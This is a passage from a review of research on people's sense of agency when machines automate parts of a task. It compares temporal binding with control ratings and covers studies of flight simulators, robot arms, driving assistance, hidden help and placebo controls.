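The true average delay was 467 milliseconds, so participants underestimated it in every condition. In all three experiments, they underestimated it most when they had pressed the button themselves.

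Regression to the mean does not explain why Suzuki got a different result. It was about as strong in Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment as in their second, so grouping the delays had not reduced it. They also found the difference between real and fake hands when they mixed the delays. Their remaining, tentative explanation is that Suzuki's hand-tracking camera recorded movements less precisely than their own hand-held controllers.

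Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention rather than causality, but their experiments support at most the claim about intention. The button caused the tone in every condition, so they could not measure what causation contributes. Participants also moved their hands in only one condition, so the extra shortening could come from the movement, as Kong's results suggest, rather than from the intention behind it.

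### How the method changes the answer

A designer comparing two versions of a product would probably test them online, where she can recruit hundreds of people cheaply. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) examined whether online testing works. People at their own computers either pressed a key and saw a button go down on the screen, or watched a drawn hand press a button that then changed colour. The delay between the press and its outcome ranged from 200 to 2,600 milliseconds. Some participants typed an estimate of the delay, and others reproduced it by pressing the space bar twice.

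The two ways of answering gave different and often opposite patterns. People who reproduced the delay made it too short, and their error grew as the delay got longer. People who typed a number underestimated the shortest and longest delays but overestimated those in the middle. At five of the seven delays, whether acting or watching made the delay seem shorter depended on the method. In a second experiment, Silver and colleagues told some participants that another person had produced the responses they saw, and the effect of this story also depended on the method.

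These results are weak evidence about binding itself, because people who only watched mostly gave shorter estimates than people who acted, the opposite of what binding predicts. Silver and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their own design. The drawn button went down instantly, whereas someone who presses a real key may feel that the interval began when she decided to press or when her finger started to move. Only 136 of the 210 people in the first experiment remained after exclusions. Other researchers have found binding online with the clock method. Still, a designer who used one method could have reached the opposite conclusion with the other.

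The type of key also affects temporal binding. In *Temporal binding as multisensory integration*, Klaffehn, Sellmann and colleagues (2021) had people press either an ordinary key, which goes down with a definite click, or a flat force sensor, which gives no clear signal of when the press happened. The same tone followed half a second later. The perceived time of the action shifted by 27 milliseconds for the key and 81 for the sensor. The perceived time of the tone shifted by 69 and 56, so total binding rose from about 96 to 137 milliseconds. The larger shift of the action was only just statistically significant, but cue integration predicts it, since a vaguely timed event should move more towards a clearly timed one. If binding measured agency, these results would imply that people feel more in control when they press the sensor than when they press the key.

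### What people rate when they rate control

A control rating at least concerns what the researcher wants to know, but it has familiar weaknesses. According to *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, or hindsight may distort their memory. They also tend to claim more agency when things turn out well. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites a review in which good and bad outcomes affected ratings much more consistently than they affected binding.

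Experimenters word the rating question in different ways, and people can answer each version differently. Some ask how much control people had, others how responsible they felt, and others how confident they were that their keypress produced the tone. A manager who approves a report written by an AI system may feel fully responsible for it even though she had little control over its content.

Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs*, separated three such questions. Participants tried to get a particular colour from pie charts whose coloured slices stood for possible outcomes, with larger slices for more likely ones. Sometimes they chose between two charts, and sometimes the experimenters assigned them one. A random draw then decided the colour. The researchers could vary control and predictability separately by changing the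 number and size of the slices and by giving or withholding the choice. After each selection, participants rated their control, the predictability of the outcome and their responsibility for it.

The three ratings correlated only moderately. Responsibility ratings varied most, and the features of the task explained them least. Two people with the same chart and the same choice could therefore feel quite different levels of responsibility, so the average responsibility rating is less informative about the task than the average control rating. When users are asked in a survey whether they feel "in charge", they have to decide for themselves which of the three the question means.

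Other questionnaires ask about control in general rather than about a particular event. In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) set out to measure people's general belief that they control their minds, bodies and immediate surroundings. They wrote 36 statements and kept 13, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six express agency, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "I am the author of my actions". The other seven express its absence, such as "My actions just happen without my intention" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me".

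In the answers of 236 students, the positive and negative statements formed two separate groups, although Tapal and colleagues had expected all the statements to measure one thing. The two groups correlated at only −0.39, so someone who strongly agrees that she controls what she does will not necessarily deny that her movements are automatic. Scores were fairly stable when 91 of the students answered again two months later, with correlations of 0.78 for the positive statements and 0.74 for the negative ones.

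Another 408 adults completed the scale along with questionnaires on related beliefs. People with higher positive scores were more likely to believe in free will (correlation 0.49) and less likely to think that outside forces determine what happens to them (−0.35). These correlations are moderate, so the scale seems to measure something distinct from those beliefs. But its scores are stable, which makes it unsuitable for judging a machine. A pilot's general belief in her own agency should be much the same whether or not the autopilot is on.

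### When the two measures disagree

If binding and ratings both reflected the sense of agency, people who showed stronger binding should also tend to give higher ratings. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 people in Budapest. In one task, participants pressed a key, heard a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds, and reproduced the delay. In another, they judged the loudness of tones. People often hear a tone as quieter when they have produced it themselves, and some researchers also use this as a sign of agency. Between blocks, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that their keypresses had produced the tones.

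Binding scores at different delays correlated with each other at between 0.41 and 0.72, so the scores were not just noise. But their correlations with the ratings from the same task were only 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, and none of them was statistically significant. Neither binding nor the ratings correlated significantly with the loudness effect across the whole group.

The test may have been too easy for the ratings, because it was fairly obvious that the keypresses caused the tones. Dewey and Knoblich acknowledge that the measures might agree better when people are unsure. Two measures can also respond to the same changes without correlating across people, just as two thermometers can both show that a room has warmed up even if each is off by a different amount in every house. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* reports that some changes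 in the experiment affected ratings and binding in the same way, although the two never correlated significantly.

But the measures can also respond differently to the same change. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall that Dewey and Knoblich describe, one person started a movement that carried a passive partner along. Both showed binding, but only the person who started the movement reported agency. Silver and colleagues cite work by Le, Burke and Bayliss in which an artificial partner raised the implicit measure and lowered the explicit one.

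Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026), in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, took both measures after every trial. Participants in virtual reality pressed a button to switch on a lightbulb, or an experimenter pressed it with the participant's finger. The bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. Participants estimated the delay and rated from 1 to 5 how much they had caused the bulb to light. In the first experiment, their virtual hands stayed still. In the second, with 35 new participants, the virtual hands moved with the real ones.

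Control ratings were higher for active presses than for passive ones in both experiments, but binding was not consistently stronger. With still hands, active presses shortened the perceived interval no more than passive ones at 200 milliseconds, and less at 400 and 600. With moving hands, active presses shortened it more than passive ones at 200 milliseconds, no more at 400, and less at 600. Ratings and binding correlated significantly only for active presses at the shortest delay in the second experiment, where people who showed more binding also gave higher ratings.

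Mariano and colleagues infer that people whose virtual hands stayed still had no implicit sense of agency. That follows only if binding is a valid measure of that sense, which is the point in dispute. The same people said they had caused the light to come on. The experiments also differed in other ways. In the second, participants practised in front of a virtual mirror beforehand and answered by touching a virtual panel. In both experiments, participants were looking at the bulb during the trials, not at their hands.

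### What each measure can support

If binding differs between two versions of a machine, people perceived the timing differently. To attribute the difference to the feeling of control, a researcher would have to match the versions in everything else that affects binding: whether people move, what kind of key they press, how long and how predictable the delay is, and whether they think they caused the result. Automation tends to change several of these at once, which makes binding harder to use in experiments such as Berberian and colleagues' flight simulation.

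Binding is also a poor guide to one person's experience of one event. In the original experiment, a typical volunteer's judgements varied by 57 to 89 milliseconds from trial to trial, about as much as the whole effect, so the effect showed up only in averages over many trials. The method works only if the outcome follows the action within a few seconds. If an AI agent takes twenty minutes to book a trip, that is far too long to time with a clock hand that goes round in 2.56 seconds, and nobody has shown that binding survives such a delay.

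Ratings work over any length of time and for a single event, so they are the only practical choice for most delegated work. If the question specifies which decision people are rating, and whether they are rating control, predictability or responsibility, the answers can show what people believe about their part in a result, but not whether that belief is true. In the second experiment by Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues, people took little responsibility for the last random-looking colour change, although their own keypress had triggered it.

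## Does automating part of a task reduce the feeling of control?

In most experiments, people say they feel less in control as a machine takes over more of a task. It is harder to tell how much the feeling itself changes, because automation also affects how much people move, how busy they are and which event they start timing from. Engineers worry that people who feel less in control will supervise a machine less well, but there is much less evidence for that than for the drop in ratings.

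### An aircraft on a collision course

The best-known result comes from a flight simulator study by Berberian and colleagues. The 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Avoiding another aircraft took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and engaging it with a button. Participants either did all three steps themselves or left the first, the first two or all three to the system.

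When the command took effect, a green light came on with a short sound. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants then estimated the time between their button press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did nine trials at each level, three with each delay, and then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

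With each increase in automation, the time estimates got longer and the causal ratings got lower. Berberian and colleagues took the longer estimates to mean weaker temporal binding, and therefore a weaker sense of agency. The correlation between the two measures, calculated separately for each participant, averaged −0.84.

At the highest level, participants had no button to press, so they timed the interval from the green light and its sound, which is a different timing task. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review of how people respond to human and machine partners, describes an experiment in which people judged that a lever went down earlier when it moved by itself than when they or another person pushed it. If people also place an automatic command too early, the interval after it will seem longer. The longer interval might reflect a missing sense of agency, but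 it might also come from watching instead of moving, as the experiments by Kong and colleagues suggest. The change in people's judgments at full automation is therefore weak evidence about control.

The other three levels do not have this problem, because participants always ended by pressing the same button, and the press always caused the manoeuvre. The estimates still rose from each of these levels to the next, so the difference must come from what happened before the press. Choosing a heading and turning the wheel may have made people feel more in control. But these tasks also kept them busier, which may affect how long an interval seems. They may also have made more mistakes than the automatic system, in which case the message they were timing was more often bad news. The paper gives no success rates for the different levels.

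Automation had no significant effect on the estimates when the delay was 750 milliseconds. This is odd, because in the original clock experiments binding was strong at 250 milliseconds and had almost gone by 650. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a "window of opportunity" that depends on the delays people expect from a task. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, which they do best when the illness follows after a normal time for digestion. Alternatively, automation may have lengthened the estimates by a fixed proportion. The effect at 750 milliseconds would then be only a third of the effect at 2,250, and three trials per person might not be enough to detect it.

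The correlation of −0.84 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each participant's correlation comes from only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. With four pairs, a correlation must be stronger than 0.95 to be statistically significant, so −0.84 would not be significant for a single participant. The correlations were consistent across participants, but any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 8 correlate at 0.96. The correlation therefore adds little to the separate trends in the two measures, and it does not show that both reflect the same feeling.

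The ratings are easier to interpret, but participants gave only one rating at each level and could see how the levels differed. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn that people who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently even if they feel equally in control.

Only the comparisons between the three levels with a button press hold up against these objections, and for the time estimates, only at the two longer delays. People gave longer time estimates and lower causal ratings when the machine had already chosen the heading, and again when it had also set it.

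### Sharing control of a robot arm

In the simulator, the machine took over whole steps. Other systems continuously blend the person's commands with the machine's, which engineers call shared autonomy. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can of tomato paste. A number called alpha, between 0 and 1, determined how much the robot contributed to the direction of movement:

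combined command = alpha × robot's command + (1 − alpha) × person's command

The robot's command always pointed straight at the goal. Suppose a participant pushes the joystick forward, the can is directly to the right, and the two commands are equally strong. If alpha is 0, the arm goes forward. At 0.25 it veers about 18 degrees to the right, at 0.5 it veers 45 degrees, and at 0.75 about 72 degrees. At 1 it heads straight for the can, whichever way she pushes. But the arm moved only while participants used the joystick, so they decided whether it moved even when alpha was 1.

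Each participant rated one reach at each of five settings of alpha (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) without knowing which setting it was. They rated their agreement with four statements, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Agreement with all four fell as alpha rose. Collier and colleagues found significant differences between every pair of settings except 0 and 0.25, and 0.75 and 1, which did not differ significantly on any statement.

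Participants could usually tell two reaches apart when alpha differed by 0.2 or more, so some probably noticed the help at 0.25 without feeling much less in control. A small drop in that feeling could also have gone undetected in a test with 24 people. *Human-machine sense of agency*, by Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, found instead that the feeling of control declined steadily as the machine became more autonomous, according to a later paper by Chen and Zhang. But in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, moderate assistance raised control ratings and only full automation lowered them.

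Collier and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52), and they suggest a trade-off between the sense of agency and performance. But this correlation combines all five settings. More help from the robot straightened the path and lowered the ratings, so path length and ratings would be correlated even if feeling in control had no effect on how well people steered.

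In another part of the study, participants could set alpha themselves with a dial. They kept it at or near 0.5 on about 54 per cent of trials and gave up the robot's help for full manual control on only about 5 per cent. The dial started at 0.5, which probably explains much of this.

### A balloon that inflates itself

A change in felt control would matter more if it also changed what people do. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied this with a game in which people inflate an on-screen balloon. Each pump earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unpredictable point, and the player then earns nothing from that balloon. They measured risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

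In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for every pump or let the computer pump every 0.3 seconds until they stopped it. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang did not measure the feeling of control in this experiment. A simpler explanation for the difference is that a player who pumps by hand can pause to think, while one watching an automatic pump has to stop it in time.

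The second experiment removed this difference by having the balloon always inflate automatically once inflation had started, so only the way it started varied. After each balloon, 43 students answered "To what extent did you feel in control of the inflation?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Level of automation | How inflation started | Average felt control |
|---|---|---|
| None | The player pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |
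| Low | The player pressed a specified key at any time | 4.58 |
| Medium | The player pressed a specified key within 2 seconds of a prompt | 4.10 |
| High | Inflation started by itself | 3.77 |

Players could stop the balloon whenever they liked at every level, and only the stopping point affected their winnings. Their influence over the money therefore stayed the same, although their ratings fell by more than a point. The ratings may still have been accurate, because players were asked about the inflation, which includes starting it. But using the ratings to judge players' influence over their winnings would wrongly suggest that it declined.

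Risk-taking changed much less than felt control. Players averaged 20.5 pumps with high automation, 21.2 with medium and 21.7 with low. These differences were statistically significant, but the average with no automation, when players felt most in control, did not differ significantly from any of the others. So this experiment only partly supports Chen and Zhang's conclusion that higher automation reduces risk-taking.

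The third experiment varied the reliability of an automatic warning that the balloon had reached about half its capacity. The warning appeared on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of trials, and the 51 students knew which percentage applied. They averaged 37.4 pumps and rated their control at 3.91 with the most reliable warning, compared with 32.5 pumps and a rating of 3.46 with the least reliable. Reliability therefore raised both felt control and risk-taking. But a player who understands the warning can work out roughly how many pumps remain, so she has good reason to keep pumping regardless of how much in control she feels. She also has more actual influence over her winnings, because she can better judge when to stop.

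Chen and Zhang argue that automation changes risk-taking by changing the sense of agency. In their analysis, felt control accounted for the whole effect of the level of automation on risk-taking, but only about a fifth of the effect of reliability. This explanation is hard to establish because players rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew the result, and the analysis included only balloons that had not burst. A player who had just won a large sum may have felt in control because she won it.

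Chen and Zhang's finding that less reliable systems went with a stronger sense of agency also conflicts with earlier work. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found that binding varied with a system's reliability only when the system displayed how confident it was. Chen and Zhang attribute the conflict to the difference between missed warnings and false alarms. But Vantrepotte and colleagues varied how often the system's choices were correct, and they measured binding instead of asking for ratings, so the results may not be comparable.

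### Cars and social robots

Most driving automation on sale today can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). Even limited help can weaken the feeling of control. In a simulator experiment described by Wen and colleagues, drivers reported a weaker sense of agency when the system steered only if the car was leaving the road than when they drove without help, probably because they could easily notice the system stepping in. Help that does what the driver is already trying to do may not have this effect. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021), 19 drivers were not told about the automatic braking and felt equally in control with and without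 it.

Researchers can hardly use temporal binding to study drivers, because the method needs a gap between an action and its effect, and a car that responded late to the steering wheel would be hard to drive. Ratings of control are more practical, but asking for them interrupts the driving, so researchers usually collect them at the end of a drive. A single rating can therefore cover both several minutes of ordinary driving and a moment when the driver had to struggle against the steering wheel.

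Experiments with robots have less consistent results. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 22 studies of robots that can work without a human operator, such as tutors, companions and delivery robots. Only seven measured the sense of agency. The rest measured autonomy, mostly defined as acting willingly and in line with one's own values. In two experiments, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than alone. But no feature that Glawe and colleagues examined, such as how human a robot looks or how well it adapts to its user, consistently raised or lowered the sense of agency or autonomy.

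Of the seven studies, four used only binding, two used only ratings, and one used both. Their findings are hard to compare because the two measures can give different results for the same task. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found that people who gave a computer a specific instruction judged that they had caused a meaningful outcome but showed no binding for it.

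### Does feeling less in control make people worse supervisors?

Engineers have long known that people who only supervise a machine are slow to notice its faults and to work out what to do about them. They call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The usual explanations are that supervisors become less vigilant, trust the machine too much or lose track of the situation. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that a reduced sense of agency also contributes. On this view, a pilot who no longer feels she is flying the aircraft pays less attention to it, so she notices a fault later.

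Most of the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid more attention to things they controlled and remembered them better. Other experiments recorded weaker brain responses to the results of an action when people had a reduced sense of agency. These findings make it plausible that felt control affects monitoring, but they do not show that it affects how quickly an operator intervenes.

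Driving studies measure intervention, but they seldom isolate the feeling of control. In one experiment, drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed, and the difference was larger for older drivers. Wen and colleagues think this was probably because the drivers were not ready to move and needed time to switch tasks. A driver whose foot is away from the pedals will brake later whether or not she feels in control. In another study, reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but some still failed to prevent a crash. Those drivers were evidently not engaged enough in driving, but that could be because they trusted the car too much, not because they felt less in control.

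George and colleagues tested the link more directly by measuring both felt control and reactions in the same drives. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered a simulated car that overtook slower traffic at a fixed speed. In every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, drivers rated their agreement with "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

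George and colleagues expected drivers who felt more in control to react faster, but higher ratings of control went with slower reactions (p = 0.014). The ratings were unrelated to how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. Feeling in control may have made drivers complacent. George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who reacted late had to make larger corrections, which made them feel more in control.

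George and colleagues compared two steering systems. In one, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers felt more in control with the first system and also reacted faster with it, which does not fit the idea that feeling in control makes people complacent. But the researchers detected the start of a reaction differently in the two systems, so the measurement may explain part of the difference in speed.

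The link between higher ratings and slower reactions is also uncertain. George and colleagues, who regard their findings as preliminary, tested 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour, including this one. Even if none of the 15 were real, the chance of at least one result this strong would be up to about one in five. Drivers also gave their ratings after the near-collision, so how they handled it could have affected how in control they felt. To find out whether feeling in control makes drivers more alert, researchers would have to measure the feeling before the system fails, or change it without changing the driving task.

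## When do people feel in control although a machine does the work?

People usually feel less in control when a machine takes over whole steps of a task, as in Berberian and colleagues' flight simulator. But if a machine corrects their movements in real time and the results improve, they can feel at least as much in control as before. They may also feel in control when they use a setting that doesn't work as labeled.

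### A joystick that matters less and less

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada had 60 people use a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar. The bar slid left and right unpredictably and kept changing width. The computer changed the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage, the level of automation:

displayed distance = (1 − level of automation) × distance the joystick alone would have produced

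Suppose a participant holds the joystick where, without automation, it would put the cursor 100 pixels left of centre. With 33 per cent automation the cursor appears 67 pixels to the left, and with 90 per cent it appears only 10 pixels to the left. With full automation it stays at the centre wherever she holds the joystick. Her influence shrinks in the same proportion, so at 90 per cent automation her movements shift the cursor only a tenth as far as they normally would.

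The experimenters did not tell participants about the automation, and they hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that nobody would see it start moving by itself. The cursor also vanished if a participant stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed. One group of 30 did trials at automation levels from −66 to 66 per cent, with the computer making tracking errors larger at the negative levels. Another group did trials at levels from 80 to 95 per cent. Both groups also did trials with manual control and full automation.

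| Level of automation | Felt control compared with manual | Rated performance compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

When the computer helped, felt control fell below the manual level only at 95 and 100 per cent automation, where the joystick had a twentieth of its normal effect or none. The only significant rise over manual control came at 33 per cent, so Ueda and colleagues overstate their result when they write that automation increased the sense of agency until it exceeded 90 per cent. With 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a small drop at the levels in between. Still, the study detected no loss of felt control even when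 participants had only a tenth of their normal influence over the cursor.

At the negative levels, by contrast, participants had more influence over the cursor but felt less in control. At −66 per cent, a movement that would normally shift the cursor by 100 pixels shifted it by 166. Reporting less control was reasonable if they took "control" to mean being able to put the cursor where they wanted it.

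Ueda and colleagues think that felt control dropped at 95 per cent because the cursor no longer moved as participants predicted from their own movements. They think the mismatch at lower levels was too vague to notice, so good tracking had more influence on felt control. If so, the drop should come at a different level for other machines. They suggest that someone steering a tanker, which responds slowly and is hard to predict, might still feel in control at levels above 90 per cent.

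### Taking credit for hidden help

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had already found that hidden help could make people feel more in control. In their experiment, 17 students used the left and right keys to steer a dot, which moved at a constant speed, into a square in one corner of the screen as fast as they could. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each keypress, and the longer delays made it much harder to steer.

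In half the trials, the computer executed every command. In the other half, when the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any keypress that would have turned it away. It ignored about 32 per cent of keypresses at the shortest delay, 44 per cent at the middle one and 50 per cent at the longest. At the two longer delays, students reached the square sooner with this help and rated their control higher. At the shortest delay, the help made no significant difference to either. Only one student noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading for the square.

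If a student had changed her mind and steered toward a different corner, she would have found that the dot often didn't turn. But everyone wanted to reach the square, so nobody had a reason to try.

Wen and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to "goal-directed inference". People expect to reach their goal if they are in control, so when they reach it, they conclude that they were in control. This is a sensible guess when no helper is visible, and Wegner's theory predicts it, but it can be wrong because someone else's help could also have got them there. When the dot responds almost at once, people can check each turn against the key they pressed, so they rely less on the result to judge their control.

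The help changed both how the dot moved and how well the students did, so either could have raised the ratings. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, separated the two. Their participants steered a dot past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. A trial was a success if the target was white when the dot arrived and a failure if it was blue. Steering was therefore almost identical in successes and failures, yet participants rated their control of the dot higher after a success. The colour on arrival must have changed how they judged steering they had already finished.

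Help can make people feel more in control even when they know about it. In their review of driving automation, Wen and colleagues describe a replication of the dot experiment in which participants felt more in control with help even though they knew they were getting it. In a computer game by Metcalfe and Greene, players caught falling Xs with a box, and one version also counted near misses as catches. Players' feeling of control rose and fell with their scores, even when they knew that the improvement came largely from outside themselves.

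Even when a machine achieves the operator's goal, the operator may not feel in control if it moves differently from how they intend. The same review describes two kinds of help for people operating a construction machine remotely. One blended the operator's movements with an ideal path, which improved performance, and operators felt about as much in control as with manual operation. The other steered towards the goal, and operators felt much less in control. Wen and colleagues conclude that good assistance should match the operator's intention both during the movement and at the end.

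### A mouse pointer with gravity

The studies described so far used ratings. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) instead measured temporal binding, to test how much help people could get before it declined. Their 24 participants moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to either of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. Hitting the target produced a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

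The program gave the targets gravity, which drew the pointer towards the nearest one with a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9. At 3 and 6, the gravity worked only while the participant was moving the mouse. At 9, once the pointer had left the starting area, it moved to the target even if the participant stopped moving the mouse.

Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 17 milliseconds without help and 16 at strength 3. They overestimated it by 10 milliseconds at strength 6 and 5 at strength 9. Binding stayed about the same with mild help and then declined between strengths 3 and 6, although Coyle and colleagues had expected it to weaken gradually. They suggest that there may be a "sweet spot" where a computer can improve people's performance without weakening their sense of agency. Participants' comments indicated that they noticed even the mild help, so help did not have to go unnoticed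 to leave binding intact.

This is weak evidence for a threshold. The change between strengths 3 and 6 was about 26 milliseconds, roughly a third of the spread between participants, and the overall test across the four strengths only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Coyle and colleagues did not ask participants to rate how much control they felt, and those ratings might have shown a different pattern. Gravity also changed how the pointer moved just before the interval began, which may have affected when people thought they had hit the target.

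*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a similar experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, in which participants aimed at targets with a joystick while the computer controlled varying amounts of the movement. Binding weakened with more automation when participants missed the target, but not when they hit it.

But help can reduce the sense of agency even when it is aimed at the user's own task. In *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) compared nine levels of assistance in three experiments on interfaces made up of many moving modules. More assistance reduced users' sense of agency, and task difficulty didn't change this effect. If people judged their control mainly by success, help should have reduced their sense of agency less in difficult tasks, where it presumably contributes more to success.

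### Settings and buttons that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied social media feed settings that did not work as described. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a control setting, whether or not the setting worked. When the feed wasn't what they expected, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even if the setting worked at random.

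Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, partly replicated this work and found a much smaller effect. In their main experiment, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had an identical-looking placebo slider that showed a random selection at each position. The original study found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the replication, the largest average difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

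One reason is that only 28 per cent of the people with the placebo slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 per cent. The estimated effect of the working slider was no larger, and both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the slider in the 2018 study may have had a real benefit. People saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let them see more, while in the replication they could keep scrolling. Moving the placebo slider also changed which posts people saw, so they did have some influence and were wrong only about what the slider selected for.

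Beliefs about AI can produce similar effects. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who heard that an AI was adapting a game or a set of word puzzles felt more immersed or thought they did better, although there was no such AI. This happened even when the experimenters described the AI as unreliable. These experiments measured immersion and perceived performance, so they don't show that people would also feel more in control.

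Dummy controls outside the laboratory are better known, but the evidence for them varies. Smithsonian Magazine reports that New York City deactivated its pedestrian crossing buttons long ago, as computerised controls made many such buttons redundant. The buttons are now dummies, but that doesn't mean anyone installed them to soothe pedestrians. The magazine also says, without giving evidence, that the thermostat in your office is probably fake.

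A popular story about fake thermostats comes from the cartoonist Scott Adams, quoted in the blog post *The illusion of control* (2006). A maintenance man told Adams about an office where 30 women could never agree on the temperature. The office followed the man's advice to install 20 dummy thermostats and told everyone that each one controlled the area around it, which supposedly solved the problem. The story may be true, but it is a secondhand anecdote with no count of complaints before and after the change.

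Passengers cannot easily check the claim that "close door" buttons in lifts do nothing, because the doors close soon anyway and people tend to credit themselves with outcomes that occur often. To test the claim, a passenger would have to time the doors repeatedly with and without pressing the button.

### Two percentiles of freedom

People may also accept a machine's decisions more readily if they can change them a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well high school students had done in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32 per cent of those who could not change its forecasts and 76 per cent of those who could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

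A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use the model. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent did. Two percentiles is so little that even someone who adjusted every forecast in the right direction would cut the average error only from 17.5 to about 15.5. People did not use all the freedom they had, and those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3.

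Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast but do not much mind how little. Participants' choices fit this explanation, but the first two studies did not measure how much control people felt they had. Participants may instead have believed that they could correct the model's worst mistakes. Either way, more of them used the model when they could adjust it, and they made better forecasts as a result.

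Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. People were again more willing to use a model if they could adjust it. Showing them charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day had no significant effect. Participants could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, a large allowance given that the model's average error was 80, so the study doesn't test whether a token adjustment is enough.

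Adjustments can also be useful. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, 68 people made better predictions than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Someone who changes a forecast may therefore have real influence over its accuracy, so not every adjustable system is a placebo.

### Should designers try to make people feel in control?

Shneiderman's well-known rules for interface design include supporting an "internal locus of control", because users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge of the system" (quoted in Limerick and colleagues). Limerick and colleagues think designers should balance assistance against the sense of agency, particularly where a person supervises an automated system and is responsible if it fails. Jobert and colleagues add that people who feel less agency may stop using an interface or feel less responsible for what they do with it. The forecasting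 studies suggest a further benefit, since a little freedom led people to use a model that was better than their own judgement.

Ueda and colleagues propose that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to preserve the sense of agency while the machine does most to improve performance. But a designer who followed this advice could remove most of the operator's influence without her noticing. This did no harm in the tracking task, because the computer and the participant always aimed for the same point. If the computer had followed the wrong target at 90 per cent automation, a participant who tried to pull the cursor back by 100 pixels would have moved it by 10.

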